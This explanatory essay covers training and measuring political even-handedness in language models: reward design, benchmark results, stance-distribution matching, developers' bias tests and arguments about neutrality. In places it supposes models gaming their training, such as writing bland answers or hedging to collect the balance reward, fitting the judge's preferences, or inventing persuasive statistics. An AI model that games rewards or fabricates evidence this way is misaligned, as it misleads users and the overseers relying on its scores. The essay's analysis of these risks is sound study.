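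Each prompt for the balance reward is "Tell me about" followed by a topic, such as Nancy Pelosi or the Christian Coalition, with no request to take a side. Before training, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers to each prompt, one while playing a secret left-wing activist who has to seem objective and one while playing a right-wing activist with the same instructions. During training, Gemini rates the model's answer from 1 (as left-wing as the left-wing reference) to 5 (as right-wing as the right-wing one). The midpoint, 3, earns 4 points, a mild slant in either direction earns 2, and a strong slant earns 1.

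A model could collect those 4 points by writing something too bland to have a slant. Gemini therefore also scores the answer's substance. An answer that lists facts without evaluating them gets 0 points, a detailed answer that ends with an empty line such as "the debate continues" gets 1, and a detailed answer that reaches a real conclusion gets 3. The reward is:

reward = balance × substance

For "Tell me about gun control", this works out as follows:

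| Answer | Balance | Substance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists facts and evaluates nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed and balanced, but hedges at the end | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Detailed, strongly slanted | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Detailed, mildly slanted | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Detailed and balanced, with a conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 |

Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them would give 4, 5, 4, 5 and 7 points. A list of facts would then earn as much as a detailed but strongly slanted answer, and the best answer would earn only 40% more than the hedged one, rather than three times as much.

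These differences matter because the training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group consists of the last four answers in the table, the average is 6.25, and training reinforces only the balanced answer with a conclusion. But if the model hasn't yet written an answer like that, and the group consists of the first four, the average is 3.25. The hedged answer is then above average too, so the model may learn to hedge before it learns to do better.

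The other 500 prompts are requests for one side, worded as "Tell me how good" or "Tell me how bad" a left-wing or right-wing position, policy or figure is. A refusal loses 2 points and a heavily hedged answer loses 1. A direct answer with specific evidence earns 1 point, or 2 if it also deals with strong objections in a measured tone.

Phan and colleagues argue that neither reward would work alone. Training only for balance would teach a model to hedge on everything, even when the user asked for one side. If the model were trained only for helpfulness, it would argue for whatever the prompt requested, without becoming more consistent. For example, a harsh critique of Christianity and a much gentler critique of Islam could get the same helpfulness reward, as long as each was direct and cited evidence.

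Gemini scores each answer separately, and neither reward compares the answers to paired prompts, despite the method's name. Any consistency therefore has to come from Gemini applying the same standard to every topic.

### What the training improved

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They then tested it on their own benchmark, with GPT-5.5 as the judge:

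| Request | Sentiment Consistency, before → after | Helpfulness Consistency, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a paragraph describing how..." | 32.2% → 64.8% | 54.6% → 92.0% |
| "Tell me evidence that supports..." | 17.8% → 52.2% | 69.1% → 95.9% |
| "Tell me how..." | 22.5% → 62.8% | 33.4% → 95.0% |
| "Tell me how... Don't hold back!" | 12.0% → 67.2% | 43.8% → 96.5% |
| "Argue that..." | 20.2% → 60.5% | 57.2% → 96.1% |
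| Average | 20.9% → 61.5% | 51.6% → 95.1% |

Both averages are higher than those of any commercial model in the study, but the trained model still isn't symmetrical. If a slight bias counts for half a point, as the benchmark's three-point scale implies, a model with a slight bias in every pair would score 50% on Sentiment Consistency. The trained model's 61.5% is not far above that.

"Tell me how..." was also a training template, and some of the benchmark's subjects probably overlap with the training topics. The results for paragraphs and arguments are more informative. The training prompts used neither format, so these results show that balance can spread from one kind of request to another. They don't fully test the coverage explanation, because "Tell me about gun control" already asks for a short written account rather than an opinion.

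On Anthropic's public set of paired requests, the share of pairs that Qwen treated comparably rose from 82% to 98%, and refusals fell from 4% to zero. Qwen also mentioned opposing perspectives 43% of the time, up from 39%, so the improvement didn't come from dropping caveats.

Another test was much further from the training data. The model had to choose between outcomes that affected different numbers of people from different groups, and the researchers used its choices to calculate how much it valued each group's lives. Its valuations of people with various political orientations differed from its valuation of moderates by an average factor of about 28 before training and about 5 after. For public figures, the factor fell less, from about 35 to 15.

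### Who decides what counts as balanced?

This result comes from only one mid-sized model. It started with lower Sentiment Consistency than any of the commercial models, so a more consistent model might improve less.

The results also depend on AI judges. Gemini wrote the reference answers and scored the model's answers during training, so it effectively determined what counted as balanced. If its left-wing references are mild and its right-wing ones are strong, the midpoint between them leans right. For example, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), references at −0.4 and +0.8 have a midpoint of +0.2.

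Phan and colleagues audited four models before choosing one to write the references. GPT-5.5 produced usable pairs for only 44.6% of topics, mostly because its left-wing and right-wing versions were too similar, while Gemini did so for 97.6%. The researchers checked whether the two references differed and whether either leaned the wrong way, but not whether they were equally far from the centre.

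Using GPT-5.5 for the final scores reduces the risk that the model had only learned to write what Gemini scores highly. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was the judge, the trained model's Sentiment Consistency was 45.2% instead of 61.5%. It still scored higher than every comparison model under all four judges, so the improvement is more certain than its size. The paper includes no human ratings, and people often disagree with models about what counts as political bias.

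Symmetry is also the wrong goal when the evidence strongly favours one side. Phan and colleagues say their method leaves consensus positions alone, and the judge's list of biases includes giving a fringe view equal weight. But the balance reward is still highest halfway between two partisan answers, and left and right disagree on some subjects with a scientific consensus, such as climate change. The helpfulness reward could also teach a model to invent persuasive figures for both sides, because the judge's instructions call for specific statistics and named examples but don't require it to check whether they are true.

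Rewarding conclusions may also conflict with developers' rules. OpenAI wants its models to describe the positions on a moral question without taking one, but an answer that does this could earn 4 points instead of 12. The conflict is only partial because the judge accepts qualified conclusions. For example, a model could state which gun laws have good evidence behind them without endorsing either party's programme. But a developer that wants its model to withhold judgment would have to change this part of the reward.

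### Did the gap itself get smaller?

Phan and colleagues didn't compare stated with revealed leaning, so their results can't show whether training closes the gap between them. Their closest measure of stated leaning was a forced-choice test in which the model repeatedly chose which of two policies, from a set of 136, it would prefer the US government to adopt. They placed the model on an axis with American politicians, whose preferences another language model had simulated. Training moved Qwen from −8.1 to −5.0 on this axis, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. The paper calls these revealed preferences, but the researchers asked the model directly which policy it preferred, even if it couldn't hedge.

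The model's forced choices therefore moved towards the centre, and its writing became more symmetrical. Both can happen without narrowing the gap. Suppose a model's articles go from −0.4 to −0.1 and its direct answers from −0.5 to −0.3. Both are more balanced, but the gap between them has grown from 0.1 to 0.2. The benchmark and the policy test use different issues and scales, so researchers can't calculate the gap from them. They would need to compare the model's direct answers and articles on the same questions, before and after training.

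### Setting how often each view appears

Under stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues proposed in 2026, the developer decides how often each perspective should appear in a model's output. The method adds a penalty to the usual goal of preference training, which then becomes to maximise:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(p ‖ p₀) − (1/η) × KL(s ‖ q)

The first two terms are the same as before. In the new term, q is the target mix of perspectives, s is the mix in the model's responses, and η sets the strength of the penalty, which grows as η shrinks. With only two perspectives, left and right, the solution is:

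odds of left = (odds without the target)^(1 − α) × (target odds)^α, where α = β/(β + η)

In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred the left-leaning article and, with β at 5, 88% of the model's articles leaned left, which is odds of about 7.6 to 1. If the developer wants equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles, the target odds are 1. With η at 5, α is 0.5 and the odds fall to the square root of 7.6, or about 2.8, so 73% of articles lean left. With η at 1, the share is 58%.

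The target also limits how far training can push the model. In this example, the left-leaning share would approach 100% as β increased in ordinary preference training, but would never exceed 60% with η at 1.

Dierking and colleagues prove that, in the ideal solution, the target changes only how often each perspective appears, not the relative probabilities of responses within it. This is a serious limitation for political writing, because a target of half left and half right would still give each user a slanted article. A developer that wanted every article to be balanced would have to put most of the target on the middle of the scale.

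The researchers' own experiments did the opposite. Both targets gave no weight to the midpoint of the seven-point scale on which a judge placed answers, because the aim was to represent opposing views. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3 8B on questions about cultural values, not politics. In each run, a reward model pushed answers towards one side of one value while the target applied to a different value. The distance from the target, measured as KL divergence, fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. The second run improved mainly because neutral answers fell from 24% to 14%.

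Meanwhile, the models came to favour the rewarded side of the other value 97% and 91% of the time. The target didn't stop the reward from working, but it didn't protect a value that had no target. A target for gun control might therefore not reduce slant in articles about immigration.

These results are preliminary. The same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged the answers during training and afterwards, so the trained models may have learned how that judge classifies each stance. The practical version of the method also pools answers to all the relevant questions instead of matching the target on each one. A model could meet an even left-right target by always leaning left on guns and always leaning right on taxes. For politics, a developer would probably need a target for each issue.

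### How developers train and test for balance

Anthropic rewards Claude during training for responses that match written character traits. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the traits Anthropic has used since early 2024. One is to answer questions so that a reader could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to discuss subjects such as abortion and gun control without giving personal opinions. Nearly all the published traits describe how Claude should answer questions and hold discussions. The main exception is a rule against generating rhetoric for political ads or propaganda, which restricts political writing but doesn't describe what makes an article balanced. The list is only a sample, but it fits the coverage explanation.

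Anthropic's test covers more kinds of task, including requests for persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair approaches one topic from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two responses have similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest (97%), followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 Maverick (66%). The conditions weren't equal, because the Claude models had the neutrality instructions from Anthropic's website while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

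Claude's scores have since stayed close to the maximum, at 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Anthropic now routinely tests for political even-handedness, which has its own section in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

These scores are much higher than the 39.3% that Opus 4.7 got for Sentiment Consistency because the two tests use different standards. Phan and colleagues had their judge look for 38 techniques for slanting a text. Anthropic says it chose a moderately strict standard because hardly any model would pass if the test counted every difference in wording. A score of 95% therefore means that Claude gives both sides similar help, but the two texts may still differ in tone or emphasis.

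Graders also disagree about how much help is enough. When one response in a pair merely called the issue complex, GPT-5 sometimes passed the pair and Claude failed it, according to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for people in a similar test. High agreement makes the scores more repeatable, but both graders could still be using the wrong standard.

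OpenAI tests its models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of each set ranges from emotionally charged left-wing to neutral to emotionally charged right-wing. The immigration questions, for example, include one about why the US is funding "racist border militarization" and one with the claim that the country "is being invaded". The grader checks responses for personal opinions, one-sided coverage, dismissing or amplifying the user's view, and refusing without a good reason.

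Bias scores run from 0 to 1. Among the older models, o3 scored up to 0.138 and GPT-4o up to 0.107. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than earlier models. The models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones, where left-wing wording had a larger effect than right-wing wording. Even OpenAI's own reference answers didn't score zero, so the scale has no clear point at which a response counts as unbiased.

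OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, code and everything else people ask for. If one response in a hundred were political, almost 1% of the political responses could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

Neither OpenAI's test nor Anthropic's is designed to show what a model writes when a user asks for "a short article on gun control" and names no side, which is the kind of request where the gap should be easiest to see. OpenAI's examples are all questions. Anthropic's test includes many writing tasks, but it pairs requests from opposing sides of each topic, so it measures whether Claude serves both sides equally well. IssueBench includes requests that name no side, so developers wouldn't have to invent a new test.

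This omission matters more if companies have a reason to optimise for the tests. In July 2025, a US executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". A developer that wants a good score to show customers will improve whatever the test measures, and could leave the articles its model writes as slanted as before.

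### Can a model be neutral at all?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues) argues that no amount of training can make a model fully neutral. There is no neutral point between left and right, because centrism is a political position too. Declining to take a position favours whichever side is already stronger. Even a commitment to neutrality promotes particular values, such as tolerance. Neutrality is also technically difficult, because training data and raters have biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular user.

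The claim that neutrality favors the stronger side is more convincing for governments than for chatbots. A country that stays out of a war leaves the weaker side without help, but an assistant that won't give its opinion on gun control doesn't deprive either side of much. The other arguments are stronger, and the lack of a neutral point is a problem for any reward that defines balance as the midpoint between two partisan texts.

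Disagreement about where the political centre lies doesn't prevent developers from closing the gap between the leaning in a model's answers to political questions and the leaning in its writing, because they only need to make the two match. Moving the centre of the scale changes both scores by the same amount, so the gap stays the same. Developers need an agreed centre only to decide what the shared leaning should be.

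Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they describe eight ways to approximate it. A model can refuse to answer, give related information without answering, present every reasonable view, or label its own response as biased. A developer can make the model treat all users alike, match it to each user's politics, or disclose the whole system's leaning. Society can also rely on many models with different leanings.

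Each method has drawbacks. Refusal is safe and fair but unhelpful. Presenting every reasonable view is fair and informative, but it produces long answers and can make weak views look as credible as strong ones. Treating all users alike does best in the paper's comparison, where its only drawback is that users can't control what they get.

None of the eight methods specifically requires a model to have the same leaning across tasks. A model could give every user the same neutral answer about gun control and still write them all the same slanted article. Fisher and colleagues suggest that developers choose a method according to the query. This is sensible, but it could itself create a gap. If the rule is to refuse opinion questions and simply carry out writing requests, the model will be neutral only when asked for its opinion.

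### Letting models state their leanings

The remaining option is to stop presenting the model as neutral. If it stated the leaning its articles show, there would be no gap, and users would know to look for the other side's arguments. Fisher and colleagues consider disclosure useful and clear, and say it leaves users in control, but they don't consider it fair or safe, because a labelled slant can still influence people.

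A label also has to be accurate, which is hard when a model's leaning varies between subjects, tasks and versions, as Grok's has. Even Arya, the chatbot that Gab advertises as conservative, often gave only left-leaning arguments in The Washington Post's test. Fisher and colleagues suggest having a model check its own output for bias, but warn that this could amplify the bias.

Phan and colleagues mention another way to choose a leaning openly. Developers could train a model towards the recommendations of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected people who deliberate about policy, rather than towards the midpoint on each issue. Users could then inspect and criticise the source of the model's positions. However, the version they cite simulates the assembly with language models, so any slant in those models could affect its recommendations.

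Having many openly partisan models would help only if people used more than one. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their views, so conservatives and liberals might each choose an assistant with their own slant. Each assistant's answers would then have the same slant as its articles, but its users would see fewer opposing arguments than they get from today's balanced replies.
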